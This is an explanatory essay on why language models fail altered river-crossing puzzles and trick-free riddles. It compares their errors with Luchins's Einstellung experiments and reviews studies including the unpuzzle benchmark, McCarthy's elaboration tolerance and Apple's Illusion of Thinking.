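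Reasoning did not help every model equally. Kimi K2, another Chinese model, did very badly without it and reached about 50 percent with it. To the programmer, DeepSeek V3.2 seemed to suffer from overthinking when its reasoning was on. Some requests to the open models also timed out, which may have lowered their scores by a point or two.

These scores cover the whole collection, not just river crossings. By January 2025 it had about 54 prompts, only three of which were one-trip river variants. If all 54 counted equally, a model could fail all three and still score 94 percent, and a model that scored 30 percent could have got all three right. The rise from 30.3 to 50.1 percent is decent evidence that models had become better at reading altered questions in general, but it doesn't show whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek V3.2 would put the man and the sheep in the boat together.

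### Luchins and the water jars

cpldcpu compares the models' mistake to the Einstellung effect, in which people stick to a familiar method although a better one is available. (*Einstellung* is German for "attitude" or "setting".) The effect is best known from experiments that the American psychologist Abraham Luchins published in 1942.

Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars, A, B and C. In one problem the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, pour off enough to fill A once, and then pour off enough to fill C twice:

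127 − 21 − 2 × 3 = 100

One group worked through five practice problems, all with the solution B − A − 2C, and then critical problems that also had a shortcut. With jars A, B and C of sizes 15, 39 and 3 and a target of 18, the practised method works (39 − 15 − 6 = 18), but adding 15 and 3 is much easier. Most people in this group used the long method, while almost everyone in a control group that had skipped the practice found the short one.

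There was also an "extinction problem", on which the old method fails. For example, if jars A, B and C hold 28, 76 and 3 and the target is 25, B − A − 2C gives 42, while A − C gives 25. Many of the practised people could not solve the extinction problem, even though it takes a single subtraction.

The effect was much stronger under pressure. In one experiment, experimenters told 98 schoolchildren that the test was timed and would affect their grades, and remarked on how slow they were compared with younger classes. Only two children used the shortcut on the critical problems, and only three solved the extinction problem. Without the pressure, 70 percent used the long method and 58 percent failed the extinction problem. A warning helped, and over half of the people Luchins told "Don't be blind" used the simplest solution on the remaining problems. The effect had no significant relationship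 with IQ, so a child who fell for it was not necessarily bad at arithmetic.

The river prompts fit this design quite well. The first resembles a critical problem, since the classic plan still gets the goat across but a shorter one would do. The other two are closer to the extinction problem. The classic plan requires a wolf and a cabbage, so a solver set on using it has to invent whatever is missing.

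The parallel is weaker for how the habit forms. Luchins created it in a few minutes and, by comparing the two groups, could show that practice was the cause. A language model's habit comes from training, and a finished chatbot has no control group because no copy of it was trained without the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle.

Researchers can instead put the practice problems in the prompt. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) describes such an experiment with GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, using mathematical equivalence problems. Adding examples made the models more accurate but did not change how many steps they took. The study concludes that the models have a mental set, since they needed several steps for problems that people can solve in one. This differs from Luchins's finding that practice problems changed which method people chose.

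The mistakes differ as well. Luchins's subjects still got the right amount of water on the critical problems, but many models sent the man and the sheep on trips that made no sense under the rules of any puzzle, original or altered. That looks more like a garbled routine than a sound one used in the wrong place.

cpldcpu added that one would expect a computerized reasoning system to be immune to such a fallacy. That would be reasonable for a program that searches through the safe states, which has no habits to fall back on. A language model does pick up habits from its training text, so there is no particular reason to expect immunity.

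### How people do on altered riddles

People sometimes misread questions too, so it would be good to know how often they miss the seemingly obvious answer, which is to put the sheep in the boat and row across. The closest comparison comes from *The Riddle Riddle*, in which Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because the horse's name is Sunday. In the altered version, the cowboy rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

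The researchers asked nine models each of the 60 questions ten times, with reasoning modes off. They also tested 100 adults at Princeton, who answered six questions each.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |

People got about one in five of the altered riddles wrong, and the models got about half wrong. In 90.8 percent of the models' errors, the model answered as if the riddle still contained its trick.

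The average hides large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of all on the originals, at about 99 percent, and worst on the altered versions, at about 30. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 91 percent on the altered riddles, which is better than the people did. Opus's poor result is surprising after its good showing on cpldcpu's prompts. The two tests may well have used different versions of Opus, and they certainly asked different questions, but the contrast is a further reason not to read a river-crossing score into a result from a mixed set. (The 30 riddles include no river crossings either.)

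Fascendini and colleagues also worked around the lack of a control group. They tested how well each model had memorized the original riddles by giving it the first 40 percent of each one and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall was associated with 24 percent lower odds of solving the altered riddle. The analysis accounted for differences in riddle difficulty and model ability, so this is fairly direct evidence that memorizing the original makes a model worse at solving the altered version.

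However, the study has a gap as a human baseline for the Einstellung effect. The researchers threw out answers from people who already knew the riddle, and the low score on the originals suggests that few of the others did. People who have never heard a riddle have no habit to overcome. A fairer comparison for a language model would be people who have known the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle for years and can recite the solution. They would surely still do well with a man and a sheep, but they might do less well with the first river prompt, in which only the last sentence differs from the puzzle they know.

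### When the test is public

cpldcpu's prompts are public, so programs that gather training text from the web can collect them. The page often gives the expected answer or a strong hint under the question. A model released after May 2024 may therefore have trained on the altered puzzles as well as the originals. If so, a higher score could just mean that it memorized a second answer.

There is no sign that this explains the improvement in DeepSeek's models, but the scores can't rule it out. Changing the prompts again could help test it, for instance by replacing the sheep with two llamas and giving the boat room for three. A model that understands the question should do just as well. Asking the original puzzle would also help, because a model that has learned the altered answer too thoroughly might take the goat across and leave the wolf and the cabbage behind. Fresh wording is even more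 important now that some developers have deliberately trained models on published variants.

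## Four people and a boat that carries 300 kilograms

In 2025 a team led by researchers at Google DeepMind tested language models on 97 famous puzzles, each edited as little as possible to make its answer obvious. The team called the edited puzzles unpuzzles, and then tested the models on the same unpuzzles in new wording. One unpuzzle is a river crossing that differs from the original by a single number.

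In the original puzzle, four people, Alex, Brook, Chris and Dusty, weigh 90, 80, 60 and 40 kg. They have 20 kg of supplies and a boat that can carry 100 kg. The solver must find the minimum number of crossings, which is nine. In the unpuzzle, the boat can carry 300 kg. The people and supplies weigh 290 kg together, so one crossing is enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights correctly but still answered five.

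### Why the small boat takes nine

The 100 kg puzzle has been on the web for years. Math is Fun's *Four Adventurers and a Small Canoe Puzzle* gives this solution:

1. Chris and Dusty cross (100 kg).
2. Dusty comes back.
3. Alex crosses (90 kg).
4. Chris comes back.
5. Chris and Dusty cross (100 kg).
6. Dusty comes back.
7. Brook crosses with the supplies (100 kg).
8. Chris comes back.
9. Chris and Dusty cross (100 kg).

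To see that nothing shorter works, start with who can share the boat. Even Dusty, the lightest, is too heavy to join Alex (130 kg) or Brook (120 kg). So Chris and Dusty are the only two people who can ever cross together. Suppose they do this *p* times, and there are *q* other forward crossings, each with one person on board. The boat comes back *p* + *q* − 1 times, and each time at least one person has to row it. The number of people on the far bank at the end is therefore at most

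2*p* + *q* − (*p* + *q* − 1) = *p* + 1

All four people have to cross, so *p* is at least 3. Alex and Brook also need a forward crossing each, so *q* is at least 2. That makes at least five forward crossings and four returns, or nine in total. The supplies need no extra crossing because they are just light enough to go with Brook.

The proof relies on rules that puzzle-setters often leave out. GeekDad (2014) states them: anyone can row, the supplies can't be divided, and nobody can push the canoe across empty. The last rule matters most because if the canoe could return empty, three loads would be enough (Alex, then Brook with the supplies, then Chris with Dusty), and the answer would be five crossings. Dividing the supplies wouldn't save any crossings, since the proof counts only people.

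Without the weights, four people in a boat for two would need five crossings. The weights raise that to nine because only one pair can share the boat, so that pair has to keep bringing it back for the others.

Alcuin's collection has a similar puzzle about two heavy parents and their two light children. According to Bosbury History Resource, the family needs nine trips, four with one child in the boat and three with both, which leaves one for each parent. With Chris and Dusty as the children, this matches the canoe plan exactly. GeeksforGeeks' *Puzzle* gives the same nine steps, so a language model has had plenty of opportunity to learn them.

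### Claude's five crossings

Claude begins its reply with the total weight, 290 kg, and notes that this is within the 300 kg limit. In the same sentence, it says that "they can't all go at once because the boat can only carry 300kg", even though that limit allows all four people to cross in one trip.

It then states the principle that the boat should be full or nearly full on each trip across, and that the lightest person should bring it back. This is reasonable advice for a small boat, but following it here would put everybody on board at once and solve the puzzle in one trip. Claude instead gives the following plan.

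| Crossing | On board | Load | Possible in the 100 kg boat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, over | Chris and Dusty | 100 kg | Yes |
| 2, back | Dusty | 40 kg | Yes |
| 3, over | Alex and Brook | 170 kg | No |
| 4, back | Chris | 60 kg | Yes |
| 5, over | Chris, Dusty and the supplies | 120 kg | No |

The first two crossings are the same as in the old solution. The first load would have filled the old boat exactly, but it fills only a third of the new one, so the new boat is not "nearly full". On the third crossing, Alex and Brook go together, which was impossible before, so by then Claude was using the new limit. The plan gets everyone across without overloading the boat, but it takes more crossings than the minimum the question asked for.

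Claude then argued that five crossings was the minimum. It said that at least two trips were needed and that two were not enough, because Alex and Brook weigh 170 kg and leave only 130 kg for the rest. But Chris, Dusty and the supplies fit within that limit, since they weigh 120 kg, as Claude had just written next to its own fifth crossing. Claude also confused two trips with one boatload, since 130 kg is the capacity left in a single load.

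Even if the four people could not all travel together, they would need only three crossings, not five. Alex, Brook and Chris could cross, then Chris could row back and take Dusty and the supplies across. The heaviest load would be 230 kg.

The five crossings may come from a different puzzle. A version that appeared in The Independent's *Independent Pursuits* has four men who take 10, 5, 2 and 1 minutes to cross a river in a boat for two, at the pace of the slower man. The best plan sends the two fastest over, brings the fastest back, sends the two slowest over together, brings the other fast man back, and finishes with the two fastest again:

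2 + 1 + 10 + 2 + 2 = 17 minutes

This plan matches Claude's step for step if "fast" is replaced with "light" and "slow" with "heavy". It is also the plan for the bridge and torch puzzle in cpldcpu's collection. The match could be a coincidence, because anyone moving four people two at a time might arrive at the same order. Either way, Claude seems to have assumed that the boat carries about two people, which would be a reasonable assumption for most river puzzles.

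Claude's plan takes five crossings, which would be the minimum if the boat carried only 170 kg. In a three-crossing plan, whoever rows back has to cross forward twice, so the two forward loads would total at least 330 kg, and the boat could carry at most 340 kg in two trips. Only Dusty is light enough to be that rower, and the other people's weights can't be divided evenly enough to keep both loads within the limit.

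The DeepMind-led team presents the reply as an example of a model that seems aware of the change and makes up "flimsy excuses" to repeat the original solution. The excuses are flimsy, but Claude stopped repeating the original solution after the second crossing, and its answer was five rather than nine. The same model, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had answered "three" to Gowers's question about two chickens, and that wrong number did not come straight from the famous puzzle either.

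### How the team chose its questions

The team took its puzzles from Wikipedia, Math is Fun, GeeksforGeeks and similar sites. It asked the people writing unpuzzles to pick a puzzle that language models readily solve and make a minimal edit that leaves a trivial answer, ideally one that differs from the original answer.

One example in the instructions has 100 closed lockers in a row. The first person to walk past opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes every third one, and so on up to the hundredth person. In the end, the ten lockers whose numbers are perfect squares are open. In the unpuzzle, only the first two people walk past, so half the lockers are open. Gemini answered ten both times. In another example, the solver has to use a balance scale to find the one counterfeit coin among twelve, and the edited question says that all twelve are counterfeit.

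The team discusses only the weight puzzle in detail, but the collection probably contains other river crossings. To get questions that are easy to mark, the team recommends asking for the minimum number of crossings instead of how to "move all items across the river", which sounds like a reference to the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle or a close variant. A couple of river puzzles among 97 would still have little effect on a model's total score.

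In the last step of the instructions, the writers had to check that large models still gave the old solution or answer to the edited puzzle. If the models got it right, the writers had to try another edit. This selection affects how to read all the scores.

Keeping an edit only after checking that it fools a model can raise the failure rate considerably. Suppose half of all possible edits fool a certain model every time, and the other half never do. The model then fails on 50 percent of edited puzzles, but if the writers keep only edits that fooled it, it fails on every puzzle in their collection. If instead every edit fooled the model half the time by chance, the check would make no difference, because the edits that passed would still fool it only half the time on later attempts. Real puzzles are somewhere in between, with some edits more misleading than others, so the check must have raised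 the failure rate by an unknown amount.

The writers also looked for original puzzles that models already solve, so the scores on the originals are probably higher than they would be for puzzles in general. Both choices widen the gap between originals and unpuzzles.

They may also overstate how well newer models notice changes. The instructions don't list the models that an edit had to mislead, but the team was already collecting puzzles in October 2024, months before the public could use OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. An edit chosen because it misled an older model may not mislead a newer one, even if the newer one is no better at noticing changes in general.

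### The scores

Each model answered every original and every unpuzzle separately. Four people marked the answers by hand, one person per answer, and discussed unclear cases. For these scores they looked only at the final answer, so a right answer counted as correct even if the reasoning was bad.

| Model | Originals correct | Unpuzzles correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 |
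| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30.9 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 40.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 68.0% | 34.0% | 34.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 79.4% | 17.5% | 61.9 |

(The team's own commentary says at one point that the models did better on the unpuzzles, and gives the gaps as 9.1 to 54 points. The figures in its table show the reverse, and larger gaps.)

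All ten models did worse on the easier questions. GPT-4o solved 73 of the 97 originals but only 19 of the unpuzzles, although it is obvious, for example, that two socks from a drawer of identical green socks will match. How the writers chose the questions can't fully explain this, because a model that answered each question as written would have got nearly all of them right anyway. The scores don't measure how often GPT-4o would fail on an edited puzzle that nobody had checked beforehand.

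The models at the top of the table are mostly reasoning models, and the newer models in each family did better than the older ones. Small differences in score mean little, since one question is worth about one percentage point and each model attempted each question only once.

The team also tried using language models to mark the answers. These markers often rejected reasoning that departed from the solution to the original puzzle, which was the same mistake the models they were marking had made. To reduce this problem, the team gave the markers the correct solution to the unpuzzle and asked two narrower questions about how the reply compared with it, but some markers still made many errors.

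### Pieces of the old solution

A wrong answer alone doesn't show that a model was remembering something, so the four markers also looked for wrong or unnecessary material from the original puzzle or its solution, which the team calls context corruption. In the worst cases, called delirium, the answer is wrong and the reasoning is almost exactly the solution to the original puzzle.

| Model | Replies with context corruption, out of 97 | Of these, delirium |
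|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 80 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59 | 36 |
| Gemma 3 | 56 | 25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41 | 14 |
| o1 | 38 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 20 |

The team left out o3 and DeepSeek R1 because these models often gave only a final answer, with no reasoning to inspect. But when the models were wrong, they usually gave the answer to the original puzzle.

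Combining these counts with the scores shows that most wrong replies contained material from the original puzzles. GPT-4o got 78 unpuzzles wrong, and 63 of those replies contained such material. For o1, it was 32 out of 39. Across the eight models, the share ranged from about 73 to 91 percent.

The Linda problem, which psychologists use to study how people judge probabilities, led to a clear case of delirium. Linda is a bright, outspoken woman who cares about social justice. People have to say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The correct answer is "bank teller", since adding a condition can never make something more probable. The unpuzzle states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. o1 explained the original fallacy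 at length and wrongly chose the bank teller.

A corrupted reply can still have the right answer. One unpuzzle has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. The question is whether they can all end up the same color. They can, because if each purple chameleon meets a yellow one, all 47 are then maroon. In the original puzzle the answer is no, and the proof uses remainders after division by 3. o1 applied that proof to the new numbers, found that it no longer ruled out maroon, and concluded that the answer was yes without describing the 15 meetings. Its argument was invalid because failing to rule out an outcome doesn't prove it possible.

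o1 also had to count the ducks when there are two in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left. There are five. In the original, which has no chicken, the answer is three, and o1 got back to three by deciding that the chicken was a duck nicknamed "Chicken".

The closest parallel to Claude's boat is a question about a drawer of blue, black and red socks. The original asks how many socks a man has to take out in the dark to be certain of a black pair, and the answer is 38. The unpuzzle asks only for one sock for each foot, so the answer is two. o1 said four, the answer to another well-known sock puzzle, which asks for any matching pair. The team remarks that models sometimes copy from the wrong puzzle. This makes it a little more plausible that Claude's five crossings came from the puzzle about four men crossing in 17 minutes.

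Like the invented rules against eating the sheep, the remainders and the renamed chicken are hard to explain as carelessness. But the counts, like the scores, are skewed because the writers were told to keep edits that made models use the old solution. The replies prove that models do this, but the counts probably overstate how often.

### The same question in another setting

The team's main test of memorization was to disguise the unpuzzles. It took 64 of them with a numerical answer or a fixed set of possible answers, and produced a context-shifted version of each, which means a retelling in a new setting and new words with the same logic and the same answer. The 300 kg boat could become, say, a lift with a generous weight limit. (That example is invented here to show the idea.)

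A model that fails on an unpuzzle because it can't do the reasoning should also fail on the retelling, but one that fails because the text resembles a famous puzzle should do better. Every model the team tested did better on the retellings.

| Model | Originals | Unpuzzles | Retellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
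| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |

The average gain is about 11 points. GPT-4o gained about twelve questions out of 64, while o3 gained about three, which could easily be luck. The fact that all nine models improved is more convincing. If retelling made no difference and the models' results were independent, all nine would improve only once in 512 times. The results weren't quite independent, because all nine models answered the same retellings, and a few unusually easy ones would have helped them all.

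These scores are inconsistent with those for the full collection. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only six of the 97 originals there, but its score of 72 percent here means it missed 18 of 64. GPT-4o solved 19 unpuzzles in the full set and 21 in this subset. The team must have used separate answers or different marking, so it is safer to compare the columns of this table with one another than with the earlier scores.

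A more serious problem is how the team made the retellings. They had a strong model, either o1 or a version of Gemini Flash, rewrite each unpuzzle and then try to solve its own version. If the model failed, it had to write another. People checked the retellings that the model solved, and three quarters needed little or no editing.

The team kept unpuzzles that models got wrong and retellings that a model got right. Some improvement would be likely under those rules even if wording had no effect. The team also told the model doing the rewriting to highlight the puzzle's logical structure, which may have made the new versions clearer as well as less familiar.

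It is hard to say how much of the gain this explains. The check on the retellings didn't guarantee easy questions, since the best score was only 80 percent, and o1, which helped write them, got 59. GPT-4o gained the most although it hadn't written any. Still, a retelling that is clear to o1 is probably clear to GPT-4o too. It would have been better to keep every accurate retelling, whether or not a model had solved it, and to retell the original puzzles in the same way. If new wording made the originals harder and the unpuzzles easier, a general gain in clarity could not explain both results.

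*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) tested models on 1,108 ordinary reasoning questions that a program had reworded to be more obscure without changing their logic. Accuracy fell by an average of 28.8 percent across six models. Those rewrites were meant to be confusing, so they are not a proper control for the team's retellings. But they show that new wording doesn't automatically help, which makes the gains on the unpuzzles more interesting.

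Fascendini and colleagues found more direct evidence that models have memorized such texts. In their recall test, models reproduced up to 43 percent of the riddles almost word for word.

The DeepMind-led team concludes that language models imitate their training data rather than truly reason. The results on the retold puzzles don't fit well with so strong a claim, because o3 solved four fifths of them even though the texts were new. But GPT-4o still missed almost half, although the answers were obvious. Familiar wording can't fully explain its errors unless the original puzzles were still recognizable in the retellings.

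*Beyond Memorization* (2026), a study of puzzles about what people know and what they know about each other's knowledge, argues that the distinction between memorization and reasoning is too coarse for newer models. Its results suggest that these models often succeed by reducing a new problem to a familiar one. This habit would cause trouble when the new problem shares most of the familiar structure but lacks the one thing that made the original difficult. Claude's answer about the 300 kg boat seems to be an example. Claude used the new limit and produced a plan that works, but it still treated the question as one about who should row back.

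## Missionaries and cannibals when everyone fits in the boat

A programmer whose program only has to solve the missionaries and cannibals puzzle can cheat, in the extreme case by having it print the eleven-crossing solution. To prevent this, McCarthy (2003) proposed in *Elaboration Tolerance* requiring the program to handle about twenty altered versions as well. An elaboration is a change to the story, such as a bridge or a bigger boat, and a reasoner tolerates the change if it can take it into account without starting over. People do this easily. For example, if they hear that there is also a bridge, they have everyone walk across it instead of using the boat.

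McCarthy had already made a related point in *Missionaries and Cannibals* (1980), a section of a paper on logic. He imagines someone who hears the puzzle and suggests crossing by a bridge half a mile upstream. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out either. If told there is no bridge, this person proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse, or that the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two row. The last idea would get all six across in one trip.

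McCarthy's answer was a form of reasoning called circumscription, which assumes that nothing relevant exists beyond what the puzzle and common sense imply. Unlike in ordinary logic, a new premise can undo an earlier conclusion. If someone adds a bridge to the story, for example, it no longer follows that everyone must use the boat.

ChatGPT has mistakenly added a cabbage to the question about a man and a goat, and has kept the return trips even when the boat was 100 feet long.

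### Hats, oars and a bridge

Some of the changes on McCarthy's list make no difference, and others make the puzzle longer, easier or impossible.

| Change to the story | Effect |
|---|---|
| Everyone has a different hat, and they can swap | None |
| There is one oar on each bank, and the boat needs two oars to carry two people | A cannibal fetches the other oar first, which makes 13 crossings |
| Only one missionary and one cannibal can row | Still solvable |
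| No missionary can row | Impossible |
| There are four missionaries and four cannibals | Impossible |
| The same, but one missionary is Jesus, who can walk on water | Solvable |
| There is a bridge that two people can cross at once | Any number can get across |

(McCarthy doesn't give the figure of 13. It follows because one oar can take only one person over, and that person has to come straight back before the usual eleven crossings can start.)

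The version with a bridge is the closest to a one-trip puzzle. Nobody has to bring a boat back, so the six people can cross in three pairs, each with one missionary and one cannibal. If the bridge holds six, they can all cross together.

People can get these variants wrong too. McCarthy wrote that with a boat for three, four missionaries and four cannibals can cross but five of each cannot. But according to a correction from September 2003, Joohyung Lee had shown that five of each can.

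McCarthy's main difficulty was getting a change into a program. In a formal language, changing the number of missionaries meant finding certain 3s in the formulas and replacing them, which McCarthy called "minor brain surgery". Language models have removed this difficulty, since anyone can add a sentence in English, but the added sentence may still not change the model's answer.

### A boat for six

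*Elaboration Tolerance* uses the computer scientist Saul Amarel's notation, in which three digits give the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the near bank, and each arrow is one crossing. The puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000. None of McCarthy's changes to the puzzle provides a boat for all six people, but with such a boat the solution would be a single crossing, written 331 → 000.

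- **Boat for two:** 331 → 310 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000
- **Boat for three:** 331 → 310 → 321 → 020 → 031 → 000
- **Boat for six:** 331 → 000

The plans for two, three and six seats take eleven, five and one crossings, respectively. The three-seat plan goes through the same positions as the two-seat plan but skips six of them. With six seats, only the start and the finish are left. It doesn't matter whether the cannibals are dangerous, because all three missionaries and all three cannibals are in the boat and nobody is on either bank.

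There is little evidence on how language models answer the six-seat version. The failures in the earlier sections involve farmers, sheep and four people with supplies. The larger experiments described below use a puzzle more like missionaries and cannibals, but none reports results for a boat that holds the whole group. Many models of 2024 would probably have answered "eleven", but this is a guess based on the other puzzles.

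A fair test would ask for the minimum number of crossings with boats that hold two, three and six people. A model that recites the classic plan would answer eleven each time, while one that had learned to treat every version as a trick would always answer one.

### Three actors and their agents

The best-known experiment of this kind tested whether models can find a long plan when they need one. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave several models four puzzles that can be made larger or smaller. In the river puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross. No actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too, because agents fear losing clients to rivals. The rule also applies in the boat, which holds two people when there are two or three pairs and three people when there are more.

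Apple's puzzle is the old husbands and wives puzzle with new characters. It is stricter than the missionaries puzzle because it matters which people are together, not just how many. If agents become missionaries and actors become cannibals, every solution to Apple's puzzle also solves the missionaries puzzle, but a solution to the missionaries puzzle solves Apple's only if the right individuals cross at each step.

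The team took 25 samples per model at each size. Accuracy mostly collapsed from three pairs upward, although three pairs need only eleven crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, failed with three pairs but was almost perfect on a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, where moving the stack of disks between three pegs takes 31 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings may be rare on the web, so models had seen few examples. That could explain failures with four or five pairs, but not so well with three, the size of the puzzle in Alcuin's collection and the one people have repeated ever since.

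One failed attempt, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with only two pairs, shows more clearly what went wrong. Claude sent the first actor and agent over and brought the agent back, which is how a correct plan can begin. It then rejected this start, wrongly claiming that the second actor was with the first agent and without the second, although the second agent was on the same bank. After three such errors, Claude returned to the same start and sent the second pair over. This left the first actor with the second agent and without the first, but Claude missed the violation and called the result "Perfect!" The correct move was to send the two agents over together. Apple's standard instructions even include a correct solution for two pairs, as an example of how to format an answer.

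This is a different failure from giving eleven crossings when everyone fits in the boat. In a long search, every move has to be right. If a model gets each move right nine times out of ten, independently, it will complete eleven moves only about 31 percent of the time:

0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31

A model that gets each move right 90 percent of the time would complete a single move 90 percent of the time, so an accumulation of small errors can't explain why a model misses a one-trip answer. A model that gives eleven correct crossings for a boat with six seats can already carry out the longer plan. Its mistake was treating the question as the old puzzle before it planned the first crossing. Better tracking of who is on which bank would help with Apple's puzzle, but here it would only make the unnecessary plan more accurate.

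Another of Apple's results more closely resembles the one-trip failures. On the easier puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early in its reasoning and then kept exploring wrong ones.

### Six pairs in a boat for three

The first version of Apple's study also included six or more pairs with a boat for three. Critics pointed out that these puzzles have no solution, so no model could have passed. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, state that any number of pairs can cross if the boat holds four or more people. If it holds only *k* people, where *k* is two or three, the limit is 2*k* − 1 pairs, which is three pairs for two seats and five for three.

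The limit of five holds even under the looser missionaries rule. Whenever there are missionaries on both banks, each bank must have equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals, because extra missionaries on one side would mean extra cannibals on the other. Say there are *N* of each. The crossing that first splits up the missionaries takes at most three of them, so at least *N* − 3 stay behind. The boat then has to come back with one missionary and one cannibal to keep the numbers equal, which leaves at least *N* − 2 missionaries on the near bank. (The missionaries could also all come back, but that only undoes the split.)

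From there, one missionary and one cannibal can cross, but one of each then has to bring the boat back, which leaves the group where it started. The group can make progress only if all the missionaries on the near bank cross at once. Since the boat holds three, *N* − 2 can be at most 3, and *N* at most 5.

With a fourth seat, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, so each round trip moves one more pair across. This works for any number of pairs and takes 2*N* − 3 crossings.

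In a later version of the study, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs. They wrote in their reply that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size, which understates the problem, since the puzzle can't be solved. But they also argue, correctly, that their main finding stands because the models had mostly collapsed by three pairs. The impossible cases made the results look worse only for larger numbers of pairs.

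Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable cases only, ten times each, with boats for two to four people and between two and 100 pairs. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That case is easier than its size suggests, because repeating the same round trip solves it in 197 crossings, and a model that has found the pattern mainly has to keep count.

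Gemini had the most trouble with four and especially five pairs in a boat for three, where no such simple loop works. The length of a plan is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to find. According to the study, the puzzle with a boat for three becomes easier again beyond five pairs, but that contradicts the study's own condition for when a solution exists.

Gemini had little trouble with two-seat boats, whatever the number of pairs. Only two or three pairs can cross in a two-seat boat, and the models in Apple's study had collapsed at three. So that early collapse was not a limit on reasoning models in general, even in 2025.

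The range of this rerun also allows one case that can be solved in a single trip, two pairs with a boat that holds four. The study doesn't discuss it.

### Did the models use the wrong rule?

One reader who tried Apple's puzzle on several chatbots wondered whether they were applying the rules of slightly different river crossings they had learned. If so, the failures would resemble the one-trip cases in that a familiar puzzle would be interfering with a new one.

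With three pairs, the eleven crossings that McCarthy prints also solve Apple's puzzle, provided the right people make them, so reciting the classic plan would have been a good start. Only actors move during the first four crossings, and it doesn't matter which ones. On the fifth, the agents of the two actors already on the far side must cross. On the sixth, an actor must come back with their own agent. After that, the choice of individuals no longer matters.

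A model that reproduced the plan but picked the individuals at random would get the fifth crossing right a third of the time and the sixth half the time. It would solve the whole puzzle one time in six and would never make a mistake before the fifth crossing.

Apple's results fit this only loosely. Shojaee and colleagues write in one place that the models made only four correct moves, which would put the first mistake at the fifth, where the names start to matter. Elsewhere they write that the first wrong move came as early as the fourth.

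Claude's failed attempt with two pairs is evidence against the idea that it confused the puzzle with missionaries and cannibals. Its third crossing leaves two actors with one agent, which would break the missionaries rule too if the actors are the cannibals. If the agents are the cannibals, the second crossing already breaks it. Claude also restated the correct rule before misapplying it. The reader's warning to Claude Sonnet not to assume the rules matched those of similar puzzles made no difference, although a handful of tries can't settle the matter. Confusion with the familiar puzzle may explain some of the failures with three pairs, but losing track of who was where better explains Claude's failure with two pairs.

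### River crossings of different sizes in 2026

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. Its river crossing follows the same rule as Apple's and varies both the number of pairs and the size of the boat. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro performed well on it, but the other four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.2, often collapsed from the second level on. A collapse here means that the model gave no complete, readable solution within its token limit, which is different from giving a needlessly long plan.

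Utsho and colleagues don't say how many people and seats each level has. They describe the lowest level as needing only "short reasoning chains", so it could include puzzles in which everyone fits in the boat.

Even if it did, the scores wouldn't distinguish a one-trip answer from the classic multi-trip plan. The program that checks the answers tests whether each crossing is legal and whether everyone ends up on the far bank, as Apple's does. It ignores the number of crossings, so with three pairs and a boat that holds six, it would accept a plan with either one crossing or eleven.

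## Reasoning models that notice the change and set it aside

A one-trip variant takes almost no planning. The solver only has to notice the change and act on it. Long reasoning should help, because it gives a model time to reread the question and notice that it is repeating an old solution.

Studies from 2025 disagree about whether reasoning helps. In one, turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet much worse at altered puzzles. In another, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved twice as many as GPT-4o. Hardly any of the questions in these studies are river crossings, so the results are only indirect evidence about those puzzles.

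### Eighty trivial puzzles

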